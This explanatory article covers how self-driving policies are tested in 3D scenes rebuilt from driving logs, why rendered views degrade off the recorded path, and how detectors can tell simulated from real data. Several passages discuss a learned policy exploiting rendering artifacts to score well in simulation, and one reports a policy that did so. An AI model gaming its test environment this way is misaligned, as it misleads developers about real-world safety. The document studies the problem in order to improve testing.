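# Testing self-driving systems in scenes rebuilt from driving logs: what gives the simulation away, and can a learned driver exploit it?

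## How a recorded drive becomes a scene that can be driven again

Developers of self-driving cars test their software on public roads, on recordings of earlier drives, and in simulation. Resimulation combines the last two. A developer fits a 3D model of the street to the camera images and laser scans from one real drive, then lets the driving system choose its own path through that model. A renderer computes new sensor data as the car moves. The system under test is often a driving policy, a learned model that maps sensor data, and often route and speed, to a planned path or control commands. The test is useful to the extent that the policy behaves as it would on the road. However, rendered images differ from real ones, and a learned model may respond to differences that a person overlooks.

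Companies use this method daily. *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, a guide NVIDIA wrote with the carmaker Li Auto, gives NVIDIA's volume as 4,000 reconstructed scenes and four million clip evaluations a day. Li Auto reports hundreds of thousands of runs a day, including runs for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a score. These figures come from the companies themselves and don't measure how accurate the runs are.

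### What plain replay cannot answer

A driving log holds what the sensors recorded along the one path the car took. A developer can play the log back and check which objects the tested system detects or which plan it proposes, but the plan has no effect on the next frame. If the system drove 20 km/h slower than the recorded car, it would fall about 5.6 metres further behind every second. The log would contain an image from roughly the system's position, but taken earlier, when the other traffic was elsewhere. If the system steered a metre to the left, the log would contain no image from its position.

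Under replay, a self-driving system cannot act and then observe what its action changed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave this as the reason for *UniSim*, the simulator they built at the self-driving company Waabi. They wanted a closed loop, a test in which the system's own actions determine what it senses next. Simulators based on game engines, such as CARLA, already offered one, since a game engine can draw a street from any position. But people have to model the streets by hand, and Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, still see significant gaps between such video-game imagery and the real world. Reconstruction from logs promises views from any position that look like the original recording.

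### Two ways to store a street

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores a scene in the weights of a neural network. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced it in *NeRF* (2020). The network takes a position (x, y, z) and a viewing direction (θ, φ), and outputs a colour c and a density σ, which measures how strongly the matter at that point blocks light. Colour can vary with the viewing direction, as a reflection does, but density depends only on position. This restriction keeps the content of the scene the same from every viewpoint, according to a later review also titled *NeRF* (2022).

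To find the colour of one pixel, the renderer sends a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at N points along the ray, and blends the answers:

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here C is the pixel's colour and c_i is the colour at the i-th point, counted outward from the camera. The opacity α_i lies between 0 (clear air) and 1 (solid). The product is the share of light that gets past all the nearer points, so w_i is the weight of point i in the final pixel. In a NeRF, the opacity is computed from the density σ_i as α_i = 1 − exp(−σ_i δ_i), where δ_i is the length of ray that point i represents. If a ray crosses clear air (α = 0), clips the edge of a parked car (α = 0.8) and ends at a wall (α = 1), the weights are 0, 0.8 and 0.2, so the pixel's colour is 80% car and 20% wall.

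Every operation in this sum is differentiable, so gradient descent can fit the scene. The fitting program renders a pixel that a real camera recorded, compares its colour with the recorded one, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Besides the images, it in principle needs only the camera's position and orientation for each one. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that driving logs are difficult because things move and because a car driving straight ahead collects views that are nearly alike. Most driving methods therefore add lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The weights w_i also give an expected distance along the ray, Σ w_i t_i, where t_i is the distance to point i, and the program can penalise any difference between this and the lidar measurement.

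UniSim's training objective adds together the pixel error, a perceptual error computed by a pretrained network, and the lidar errors in distance and in the strength of the returning beam. It leaves out the 5% of rays with the worst depth error, treating them as noise. A further term trains a discriminator network to distinguish patches rendered at recorded camera positions from patches rendered at slightly shifted ones, and trains the renderer to make the two look alike. Blending along each ray produces a coarse map of features instead of colours, and a convolutional network turns that map into the image, so a learned decoder produces part of what the tested system sees.

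Gaussian splatting replaces the network with an explicit list of objects. In *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023), a scene consists of a great many coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids with soft edges. Each has a centre μ, a peak opacity o, a colour that can vary with the viewing direction, and a covariance matrix Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ, in which S holds the lengths of its three axes and R its rotation. The renderer projects every ellipsoid onto the image, where it becomes a flat elliptical spot with covariance Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ; W converts world to camera coordinates and J is a linear approximation of perspective. At a pixel that lies at an offset Δ_i from the centre of spot i, the opacity is

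$$\alpha_i=o_i\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_i^{T}\,\Sigma_i'^{-1}\,\Delta_i\right)$$

The blending formula is then the same as for a NeRF (see the survey by Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Learning-based 3D Reconstruction in Autonomous Driving*), but the α's and c's come from a different source. Fitting also works the same way, except that gradient descent now moves, stretches and recolours ellipsoids. In driving scenes, these often start at the lidar points.

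Splatting is faster because the renderer queries no network at points in empty space. It sorts the ellipsoids by distance and, for each small tile of the image, processes only those that overlap the tile, which allowed the original method to render at least 30 frames a second at 1080p. Support for lidar came later. *SplatAD* (2024) projects the same ellipsoids into the scanner's coordinates of azimuth, elevation and range, and models the beams that never return. It also corrects for the scanner's motion, because the car may travel several metres during a sweep, which can take 100 milliseconds.

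With either representation, fitting checks the scene only along rays that a sensor recorded, so errors tend to grow with distance from the recorded path.

### Layers, and why moving things need their own

Driving simulators store each moving object separately from its surroundings, in coordinates attached to its bounding box. A moving car occupies a different place in every frame, so a single static model of the scene would smear it along the street. Even if the car came out clean, a tester couldn't move it. With separate storage, each object has a list of poses (its position and orientation at each moment). To draw the scene at time t, the renderer places every object at its pose for t and blends the objects with the background. A tester can move or remove a car by editing its list.

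NVIDIA's system, NuRec, represents a scene with four layers of Gaussians and a sky. The background layer holds buildings and everything else that stands still. The road has its own layer because it is nearly flat, and the fitting process can keep it that way by penalising Gaussians that stray in height or tilt, which matters most for views shifted sideways. Cars and trucks go into a layer for rigid objects. Pedestrians need a separate layer because their limbs move relative to one another, which a single box pose cannot describe. The sky is an image on the inside of a distant cube. A standard Gaussian keeps one colour over time, so a traffic light or indicator that changed during the recording comes out frozen or blurred unless the model lets colour depend on time.

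The boxes come from human labels or automatic trackers, and both make errors. *Street Gaussians* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore also adjusts the poses during fitting. Zhou and colleagues found that adjusting them freely gave poor results, so they constrained each vehicle's poses with a simple model of how a wheeled vehicle can move.

Another weakness is that the recording car usually saw other vehicles from only a few sides. UniSim infers the unseen parts using a prior learned from many vehicles and the assumption that cars are symmetric. HUGSIM can insert any of more than 100 cars that its developers reconstructed from photographs taken from all sides. It places a soft shadow under each one, as if the sun were directly overhead. In an evening scene with a low sun, that shadow is an artifact, meaning a feature of rendered sensor data that a real sensor in the same place would not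 have produced.

### One turn of the loop

HUGSIM's published design shows the cycle in detail.

1. The renderer draws the images for all of the car's cameras at its current pose and time.
2. The driving system receives these images together with the car's own state, and returns waypoints for the next few seconds.
3. A controller, in this case a linear quadratic regulator, converts the waypoints into a steering angle δ and an acceleration a.
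4. A kinematic bicycle model moves the car. Its position changes at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ, its heading θ at v tan δ / L, and its speed v at the rate a, where L is the vehicle's length.
5. The simulator updates the other road users. A log-replay actor repeats its recorded motion whatever the tested car does; a reactive actor follows a model that responds to it.
6. The simulator checks for collisions. It compares the bounding boxes of the vehicles, and for walls and trees it counts how many background Gaussians lie inside the car's own box.
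7. The renderer draws the next images from the new position.

The interval between plans varies. *Instant NuRec* (2026), an NVIDIA paper on faster reconstruction, describes 20-second runs with a new plan every 500 milliseconds, or 40 plans per run. Each plan is based on images whose viewpoint depends on the earlier plans. A rendering error that slightly changes one plan therefore also shifts the viewpoint of the next image, possibly to one that the renderer reproduces less well.

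Errors can also enter through the controller. Li Auto requires its simulated controller to keep the car within 0.2 metres of the planned path sideways and 0.5 metres lengthwise, so that a difference between two runs reflects perception or planning rather than the physics. The company also uses a mixed procedure in which the car first follows the log, or a slightly altered version of it, on raw camera images. At a chosen moment, the driving system takes control and rendered images replace the raw ones. This gives the system a real recent history, but it also puts the change from real to rendered input in the middle of a run.

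### From UniSim to AlpaSim

UniSim (2023) was the first of these systems to run closed-loop simulation with photorealistic camera and lidar data from a single log. Its developers used eight-second recordings from San Francisco and one front camera, and Waabi did not release the code. NeuRAD, another NeRF method, extended the approach to the full ring of cameras and the lidar, with a simpler network and, according to *SplatAD*, better sensor models. NeuroNCAP then used a NeRF renderer in what Zhou and colleagues believe was the first publicly available photorealistic closed-loop simulator. It did not run in real time, and users had to script the other vehicles by hand.

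Street Gaussians applied splatting to street scenes with moving vehicles. Yan and colleagues report that it renders 135 frames a second at 1066 by 1600 pixels after half an hour of fitting. It reconstructs scenes but has no driving loop. HUGSIM added that loop while still rendering in real time. It also added a ground model for views away from the recorded path, and traffic that can respond to the tested car or try to hit it. Its benchmark has more than 400 scenarios on over 70 sequences from four public datasets.

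NVIDIA uses NuRec to build the scene and AlpaSim, a research simulator it released in October 2025, to run the policy, the vehicle and the traffic in it. Fitting a NuRec scene takes roughly 75 minutes according to *Instant NuRec*, though NVIDIA's guide gives a rate of 3.33 scenes an hour for a six-camera benchmark clip. Instant NuRec replaces the fitting with a single pass through a network that NVIDIA trained on about 40,000 clips, which takes about 1.5 seconds. To compare the two methods, its developers ran five policy configurations through 140 scenes, six times each, and did this with both kinds of reconstruction. The five configurations ranked in the same order. That supports using the fast method in place of the slow one, but it doesn't show that the order would hold on the road, because a flaw shared by both reconstructions would still leave the rankings in agreement.

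### How developers score the images

Papers in this field often use three measures to compare rendered images with real ones. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the average squared pixel error between a rendered image and a real one to a logarithmic scale in decibels, where higher values mean a closer match. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images, and lower values mean a closer match. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of such features across two sets of images, so it doesn't need matching pairs. Lower values are again better.

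The viewpoint determines which measure a developer can use. For an interpolated view, between recorded camera positions, the developer can hold back a real image and compare the rendered one with it. For an extrapolated view, away from the recorded path, there is usually no real image, so the developer has to use FID. Yang and colleagues fitted UniSim to every other frame and tested it on the rest. The PSNR was 25.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. When they shifted the camera sideways, FID was 74.7 at two metres and 97.5 at three.

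Good scores on the recorded path do not guarantee good scores off it. In the same comparison, Instant-NGP, a fast NeRF variant, scored 24.0 decibels on held-out frames, against 21.1 for FVS, which projects recorded pixels into the new view. At a two-metre shift, FVS did better, with an FID of 112.6 against 192.8 for Instant-NGP (lower is better).

### Three questions about the tested system

PSNR, LPIPS and FID compare images with images, and no driving system takes part. Once one does, three questions arise that are easy to run together:

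- Does the system behave the same on real and on rendered input? The change in its outputs when rendered data of the same scene replace the real data is the real-to-sim gap.
- Can anything tell the two kinds of input apart, for example a classifier trained for that purpose?
- Does a policy act on the difference? Artifact exploitation means that a policy chooses its actions by means of artifacts, and so scores well in simulation for reasons that are absent on the road.

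A driving system can behave the same way on real and rendered images even when the two are easy to tell apart. A detector may find the same cars in both versions of a frame while a classifier picks out the rendered one from a faint blur in the foliage. A rendered image may also look entirely real and still change how the car drives. If the reconstruction replaces a distant pedestrian with plausible pavement, the car will fail to brake.

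A policy exploits an artifact only if its response raises its score and it has had some way to learn this, most obviously by training in such scenes. A policy that drifts because the lane markings have gone wavy is responding to an artifact but not exploiting it, because drifting lowers its score. A policy trained only on real drives may respond oddly to rendered images, but it has had no chance to learn which oddities raise its score. If a classifier can tell rendered images from real ones, the images contain information that distinguishes them, but a given policy may not extract that information or have any use for it.

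If a classifier can't tell rendered sensor data from real data, that is only partial evidence that a policy can't exploit the simulation. A policy could not use the data to detect the simulation if no possible test could separate the two, but experiments don't establish this, because another classifier might succeed where one failed. Even if every image is flawless, a policy might also exploit how the simulated world responds, for instance traffic that never reacts to it.

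Li Auto checks a new reconstruction by letting the driving system drive through it in closed loop and comparing its path with the recorded one. The company treats a large divergence as a sign of a gap between simulation and reality. A close match is evidence that the system behaves the same way in both. But a car that matches the recorded path has stayed where the rendering is best, so the match is little evidence of how the system would behave a lane further over. The check also doesn't test whether the system can detect the simulation or exploit it.

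## Why leaving the recorded path leaves traces

A rebuilt scene is fitted only to the recording, so it can match every recorded image and still be wrong. The errors show up once the car leaves the recorded path, and they have several causes.

### Wrong depth that fits the recording

*NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example of a model that reproduces every recorded image exactly, although its geometry is wrong. The model replaces everything in the scene with the surface of a single sphere. Each point where a recorded pixel's camera ray meets the sphere has that pixel's colour when seen from that direction. This is possible because a NeRF lets colour vary with the viewing direction. When the researchers forced a NeRF into this state, using 50 synthetic images of a bulldozer, it reproduced those images very well but failed on views from new positions. They called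 the problem the shape-radiance ambiguity.

Ordinary NeRFs mostly avoid the shape-radiance ambiguity. To match the recorded images, a wrong shape needs colours that change rapidly with viewing direction, and the standard network represents such colours poorly because it takes in direction late and at low resolution. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with a network that treated position and direction alike. On one object, PSNR fell from 33.5 to 28.6 decibels for interpolated views and from 28.4 to 21.7 for extrapolated ones. According to *VDN-NeRF* (2023), the ambiguity remains whenever the colour function has enough capacity. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) found the resulting shape errors mainly on surfaces whose colour depends strongly on direction, which on a street would include car paint, windows and wet asphalt.

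Parallax normally corrects a wrong depth, because the misplaced point appears in the wrong position when viewed from a second camera off to one side. A car driving straight ahead supplies little parallax. In the extreme case, where the camera moves exactly along its optical axis, the depth at the central pixel cannot be recovered, as *A Survey of Structure from Motion* (2017) points out.

A small calculation shows what happens next. When a camera with focal length f (in pixels) moves sideways by s metres, a point at depth Z shifts across the image by f s / Z pixels. If the scene holds that point at depth Z + δ instead, it shifts by less, and the rendered point is out of place by

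$$e = f s\left(\frac{1}{Z}-\frac{1}{Z+\delta}\right)=\frac{f s\,\delta}{Z(Z+\delta)}$$

For example, suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the fitting placed a point at 10.5 m when it was really at 10 m. At the recorded position, the sideways shift s is zero and there is no error, because the false point lies on the same camera ray as the true one. The error is about 1.4 pixels after a shift of 0.3 m and about 14 pixels after 3 m, roughly the width of a lane.

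The error stays invisible along the whole recorded path only if the point lies directly ahead. If the point were a metre to one side, it would appear about 1.5 pixels out of place after the recorded car drove 2 m closer. The fitting program could then correct the point's position or hide the error by adjusting the point's direction-dependent colour.

Lidar helps a lot here. Cutting the depth error from 50 cm to 5 cm reduces the displacement after 3 m to 1.5 pixels. However, the beams don't reach everything the cameras see, and NVIDIA's guide notes that lidar points and camera pixels never line up perfectly.

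### Surfaces that no camera recorded

Even perfect depth gives no information about surfaces that were hidden from the camera. Suppose the left edge of a parked van is 10 m ahead and a wall stands 20 m ahead. If the car moves 3 m to the left, a strip of wall 3 m wide comes into view beside the van. In the camera from the last example, that strip is 150 pixels wide, or 15 pixels if the car moves only 0.3 m. Frames from elsewhere on the drive may have captured part of the strip. For the rest, the renderer blends whatever lies along those rays, which may produce a hole, a smear or a piece of distant background.

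Other road users show the worst visual errors, because the recording car often captured them only briefly and from one side. NVIDIA and Li Auto describe pedestrians and vehicles that look blurred or fragmentary from a new viewpoint, and *CARLA-GS* (2026) reports tearing on nearby vehicles. New sides come into view when either the tested car or the other vehicle departs from its recorded motion. If the recording shows a van only from behind, its side is missing when the tested car pulls alongside. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating the complete vehicle from a single image. A later section covers this and other repairs.

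### Colour that memorises the recorded views

In Gaussian splatting, each ellipsoid's colour is a sum of fixed functions of the viewing direction d, known as spherical harmonics. *Filling the Unseen* (2026) splits the sum into two parts, which in compact form are:

$$c(\mathbf d)=b+\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,Y_k(\mathbf d)$$

Here b is a base colour that is the same from every direction. The functions Y_k describe how the rest of the colour varies with viewing direction, and the fitting program chooses b and the coefficients a_k. With spherical harmonics up to the third degree, K is 15 for each colour channel. A single drive past an object covers a narrow range of directions, so many settings of those 15 coefficients give the same colours in the recorded views but different colours from other directions.

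*Not All Directions Are Flat* (2026) reports this overfitting in an extreme case, a scene fitted to three images. After about 3,000 steps, the error on those images kept falling while the error on other views began to rise. Average image quality fell only slightly, from a peak of 19.89 decibels to 19.68 at the end. Richer colour models may do worse. *Beyond Spherical Harmonics* (2026), which proposes one, lists overfitting to sparse recordings among its limitations. NVIDIA and Li Auto describe the same failure in driving scenes, where a model trained only on the original views can memorise them instead of reconstructing the street.

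Jia and Appia (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, have the best measurement of how much of the error in views off the recorded path comes from colour and how much from shape, though their scenes are gardens, rooms and a parked truck, photographed from many sides. They fitted each scene twice with the same number of images. The first fit left out every eighth image, so each missing view had close neighbours, and the second left out a whole sector. With the original splatting method, PSNR on the missing views averaged 5.8 decibels lower when a sector was missing. The gap was also 5.8 decibels on the 31 images that both fits happened to leave out, so the missing sector was not simply harder to draw.

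They varied the number of spherical harmonics and attributed 38% of the gap to direction-dependent colour. They treat the other 62% as a proxy for errors of shape. In three of nine scenes, adding harmonics worsened the views from the missing sector. The split could easily differ on a street, where parallax is poorer but lidar constrains the shape.

### Light and signals that belong to the recording

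A reflection in a shop window should slide across the glass as the car moves, but a reconstructed scene has no light sources or mirrors from which to compute it, only colours fitted to the recorded viewpoints. If the fitting program stores a van's shadow as dark road, the shadow stays there when a tester moves the van, and a car added to the scene has no shadow. At night, much of the light on the road came from the recorded car's own headlights, and the bright patch doesn't follow the tested car to its new position.

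*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), from the driver-assistance software company comma.ai, reports obvious lighting artifacts in night scenes. Its simulator shifted the pixels of recorded images according to an estimated depth map, rather than using NeRF or splatting. The artifacts have the same cause, because a depth map also records where surfaces are but not how light would strike them from another angle.

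Letting colour depend on recording time keeps traffic lights and indicators from freezing or blurring. It can even reproduce the digits of a countdown timer, but it also makes the signals follow the log's timing. If a traffic model made the car ahead brake two seconds earlier than it did in reality, the brake lights would still come on at the recorded moment unless the simulator controlled them separately. Li Auto's simulator does keep a braking and indicator state for each object.

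A policy that drives more slowly than the human did can also outlast the recording. If the human covered 200 m in 20 seconds, a policy driving at 8 m/s instead of 10 needs 25 seconds, and the log has no data for the last five. NVIDIA's guide calls this situation quite common and advises users to hold the timestamp at a valid value and set the positions of moving objects themselves. Holding the timestamp does no harm on a street where nothing moves. In traffic, it would also freeze colours that change over time, so indicators would stop blinking and countdowns would stick. These traces appear only when the tested car has driven more slowly than the human did.

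### How quickly the images get worse

To check the theory, a researcher needs true images from beside the recorded path. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *XLD*, got them from the CARLA simulator, where they could place extra cameras 1, 2 and 4 m to the side. The light was therefore the same on and off the path, and the position of every camera was known exactly. These are some of their results with a single front camera, in decibels of PSNR:

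| Method | On the path | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gaussian splatting | 30.87 | 23.26 | 22.01 | 19.17 |
| PVG (splatting for moving scenes) | 37.78 | 26.84 | 24.42 | 23.17 |
| EmerNeRF | 31.76 | 28.66 | 26.05 | 24.80 |

For the original method, the typical pixel error grows from about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale on the recorded path to 18 at one metre away and 28 at four. PVG's PSNR is six decibels higher than EmerNeRF's on the path but lower at every offset. Most of the drop in PSNR comes within the first metre or two, partly because once a thin edge has moved by more than its own width, moving it further from its correct position barely raises the pixel error.

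In *Para-Lane*, Ni, Du and colleagues (2025) drove each of 25 stretches of real road in three parallel lanes. Splatting scored 22.99 decibels in the lane it was fitted to, 17.05 one lane over and 16.26 two lanes over. In *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) matched repeated drives in public datasets and found a similar fall across lanes, from 21.36 to 16.37. Some of that fall comes from imperfect alignment and from changes in the light and the water stains on the road between drives, rather than from artifacts.

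Some parts of the image degrade more than others. *WildCity* (2026) compared views 1, 3 and 5 m off the path. Farther from the path, two earlier methods increasingly broke up the ground and left floating debris, while the paper's own method, which adds constraints on the ground and sky, degraded less. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) kept lane markings clear at 3 m but rendered the far background less reliably.

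### What the size of an artifact gives away

In the depth example, the displacement e is proportional to the sideways shift s, at about 4.8 pixels per metre, so anyone who could measure e could work out s. The gap beside the van shows the direction of the shift, because it opens at the van's edge on the side the car has moved towards. Together, such artifacts show roughly how far the car is from where the human drove, and on which side.

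A policy that learns by imitation is trained to output what the human did, or a path that leads back to the human's. If the simulated car is a metre too far left, the correct output is to move about a metre to the right. The policy is supposed to work this out from the lane markings and the traffic, but because the picture gets cleaner closer to the recorded path, it could also steer toward the cleaner picture. Goff and colleagues list this correlation among the limitations of their simulator and report that their policy exploited it, as the later section on training discusses.

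The artifacts can contain information that no real camera could supply. On an empty two-lane road, either lane may be acceptable, and a real image doesn't show which one the human chose. In the reconstruction, the human's lane looks sharper. This cue can help a learned driver even when the score doesn't depend on the human's path. If the human got through the recording without a crash and the other vehicles are log-replay actors, following the human's path at the human's speed is safe.

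The displacement of points in the image is a noisy cue to how far the car has moved off the recorded path. A displacement of 10 pixels could mean a shift of 2 m with a depth error of 0.5 m, or a shift of 4 m with an error of 0.25 m. The policy also has no true image to compare with, so it would have to infer the displacement from effects such as doubled edges, bent markings and gaps. However, one frame contains thousands of misplaced points, and over several frames the policy could detect whether the picture was getting better or worse. Jia and Appia found a correlation of −0.66, averaged over scenes, between image quality and angular distance to the nearest fitted view. That would account for a little under half of the variation in quality within a scene, enough for a usable signal despite the noise.

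### A limit on any detector and on any score

The difference between simulation and road has a standard measure. Fix one policy and one set of starting situations. Let P be the probability distribution of complete rollouts on the road, meaning all the sensor data and all the motion from start to finish, and let Q be the distribution in simulation. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q assign to any set A of rollouts:

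$$\mathrm{TV}=\max_A\,|Q(A)-P(A)|$$

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap.

Now give a detector one rollout, equally likely to be real or simulated. It answers "simulated" whenever the rollout falls in some set A. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-P(A))+\tfrac12\,Q(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(Q(A)-P(A))$$

The best possible choice of A makes the last difference equal to TV, so the best detector has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2.

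The total variation distance (TV) between rollouts on the road and in simulation also limits how misleading a test result can be. For any score between 0 and 1 that a tester computes from a rollout, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the expected values on the road and in simulation differ by at most TV. The difference is largest for a score that equals 1 on exactly those rollouts that are likelier in simulation and 0 on all others, which is also the best detector of simulation.

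If TV were 0.1, no detector could exceed 55% accuracy, and no simulated crash rate could be off by more than 10 percentage points. That is a weak guarantee for a careful driving system, because a policy that crashes in one real run out of a thousand could still crash in a tenth of the simulated runs, or in none.

Experiments can only put a lower bound on the distance. A classifier that is right 70% of the time shows that TV is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error, but one stuck at 50% gives no upper bound. The lower bound also applies only to the policy tested. Training changes the policy, which changes both P and Q, and the new policy may spend its time in places where the rendering is much worse.

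### Weak evidence adds up

A cue too faint to detect in one frame can become obvious over a drive. Suppose a detector computes one number from each frame, such as a measure of blur in the foliage. The number follows a bell curve with the same spread for real and rendered frames, but the two averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The best rule for classifying a single frame puts a threshold halfway between the averages. It is right with probability Φ(0.1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or about 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

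Averaging n independent frames shrinks the spread by a factor of √n and doesn't change the means. With 100 frames, the separation is 2 standard deviations and accuracy rises to Φ(1), or 84%. The total variation distance rises from 0.08 to 0.68. A camera taking ten frames a second records 100 frames in ten seconds.

Frames from one drive are not independent, because the same blurred tree stays in view for seconds. If every pair of frames has correlation ρ, n frames count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred frames count as about nine, and the detector's accuracy is 62%. More frames of the same street hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed ten. A detector can avoid this limit by using cues that exist only between frames, such as flicker or a countdown that has stopped.

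A policy usually has less evidence than a detector that examines the whole run. For example, the policy of Goff and colleagues uses image features from the last two seconds. At ten frames a second, that would be 20 frames, which gives 67% in the example above even if all the frames are independent.

### Why a detectable difference may not change the driving

A renderer might always paint one corner pixel in a shade that no real camera produces. A detector that checks this pixel is never wrong, so the total variation distance (TV) is 1 and the bound allows any difference in scores. But if the images are otherwise perfect and the policy ignores that pixel, it drives exactly as it would on the road.

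A simple linear policy computes its steering as a weighted sum w · x of the image values x, so a pattern a that rendering adds to the image changes the steering by w · a. A large pattern has no effect if its weighted contributions cancel or if it falls only where the weights are zero, while a small one can matter if it falls where the weights are large, as a lane marking displaced by a few pixels might. Real policies are not linear, but they also discard most of the information in an image.

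When a score depends only on how the vehicles moved, a tester can apply the bound to their motion and ignore the images. The total variation distance between real and simulated motion can't exceed the distance between complete rollouts, and it may be far smaller. Estimating it requires closed-loop runs in both the real world and the simulation, because a classifier trained on images doesn't measure this distance.

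The weights w are fixed during a test, but training changes them. If the pattern a helps predict where the human drove, gradient descent will tend to give it weight because doing so lowers the imitation error.

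## How perception models respond to real and rendered frames

A developer can measure the effect of rendering by running a trained model on a recorded camera frame and then on a rendering of the same moment. The scene and the model are the same both times, so any change in the output comes from the rendering. In most of these tests, the model outputs boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, or a map of the lane markings, rather than a steering command.

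Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) describe their study, *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, as the first large one to compare how perception models respond to real and rendered frames. Earlier papers, including those on UniSim and NeuRAD, had compared the two in side experiments on small sets of scenes. Lindström and Hess's team calls the real-to-sim gap the "real2sim gap", but a survey, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), uses "real2sim" to mean building simulations from real data.

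The researchers used nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras around the car, and kept 111 of its 150 validation scenes, leaving out night and rain. They fitted NeuRAD to each scene without the test frames, then rendered those frames, all of which were interpolated views.

Three of the tested models detect objects in 3D. FCOS3D processes one image at a time, PETR combines the images from all six cameras, and BEVFormer first converts them into a grid of features seen from above. The fourth model, MapTRv2, locates lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings.

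### Measuring whether the same mistakes recur

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detector can score the same on real and rendered images but behave differently on them. Suppose a street has ten parked cars, and the detector finds the five on the left in the real image and the five on the right in the rendering. Its accuracy is the same, but a planner would receive a different set of cars from each image.

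Lindström and colleagues therefore also measured detection agreement. They started from the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which gives half its weight to mAP:

$$\mathrm{NDS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mAP}+\tfrac12\,Q$$

Q measures how accurate the correctly detected boxes are in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as "parked". To compute agreement, the researchers treated the detections on the real images, D_real, as the truth and scored the detections on the renderings, D_sim, against them. Then they swapped the two and took the average:

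$$\mathrm{DA}=\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{NDS}(D_{\text{sim}}\mid D_{\text{real}})+\mathrm{NDS}(D_{\text{real}}\mid D_{\text{sim}})\right]$$

Two detections match if they lie within 2 m of each other. Identical outputs score 100, and the street with ten parked cars scores 0. If the detector mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian in both images, the agreement score rises, as it should, because a useful simulation also reproduces the system's mistakes.

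Even a perfect renderer might not reach 100, because ordinary camera noise can make a borderline detection appear or vanish. The study did not compare pairs of real images to measure how much disagreement this causes.

### A gap that depends on the model

These are the results for models trained only on real images. The last row is for a version of MapTRv2 trained and tested on images from separate places, because the standard nuScenes split has many of the same streets in both its training and test sets.

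| Model | mAP, real | mAP, rendered | Drop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |
| MapTRv2, separate places | 26.6 | 23.2 | 13% | 67.1 |

FCOS3D lost more than half its mAP on images that NeuRAD had rendered under favourable conditions. PETR and BEVFormer were almost equally accurate on real images, but PETR's drop was twice as large, so a model's accuracy on real images doesn't show how sensitive it is to rendering. The mapping model lost less than the detectors, which is consistent with NeuRAD often rendering the static street more accurately than moving objects. The mapping model's agreement figures are not directly comparable with the detectors' figures, since the mapping task has no NDS.

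Most of the loss came from missed or invented objects. When FCOS3D did find a car in a rendering, it described the car nearly as well as in a real image. Rearranging the NDS formula gives a score for these descriptions, Q = 2 · NDS − mAP. FCOS3D's NDS was 39.8 on real images and 28.8 on renderings, so its Q fell only from 47.4 to 44.1, or 7%, while its mAP fell by 58%. Detection errors are worse for a driving test than small errors in position, because a planner can tolerate a slightly misplaced car but not a missing one.

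Agreement also fell with distance for all three detectors. Distant objects cover few pixels, so slight blur removes much of the evidence for them.

### Training on rendered images, and the objection to it

Lindström and colleagues then tried to make the models less sensitive to artifacts. They continued training each model in three different ways:

- With ordinary distortions: noise, blur, colour changes, and shrinking and re-enlarging the image.
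- With NeuRAD renderings in place of some of the real training images. The renderings came from 110 training scenes, which hold about 16% of the training images.
- With imitation renderings. A second network learned from pairs of real and rendered images to add NeRF-like artifacts to any photograph. This is much cheaper than fitting a NeRF, so the researchers could apply it to the whole training set.

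Each cell below gives mAP on real images, then on rendered ones.

| Model | Original | Distortions | Renderings | Imitation renderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 / 13.5 | 32.5 / 13.5 | 31.2 / 23.5 | 32.5 / 24.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 / 20.2 | 34.0 / 20.4 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 31.4 / 26.1 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 / 29.1 | 38.9 / 31.0 | 38.5 / 31.7 | 37.5 / 33.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 / 54.0 | 65.1 / 55.2 | 64.9 / 56.0 | 62.5 / 56.8 |

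Training on renderings raised FCOS3D's mAP on rendered images by 74%, while training with ordinary image distortions had no effect on it. This suggests that NeRF artifacts affect this detector differently from generic blur and noise. Training on renderings also raised the agreement between detections on real and rendered frames, from 46.3 to 58.7 for FCOS3D and from 76.6 to 78.9 for BEVFormer. No method closed the gap between real and rendered frames for any model.

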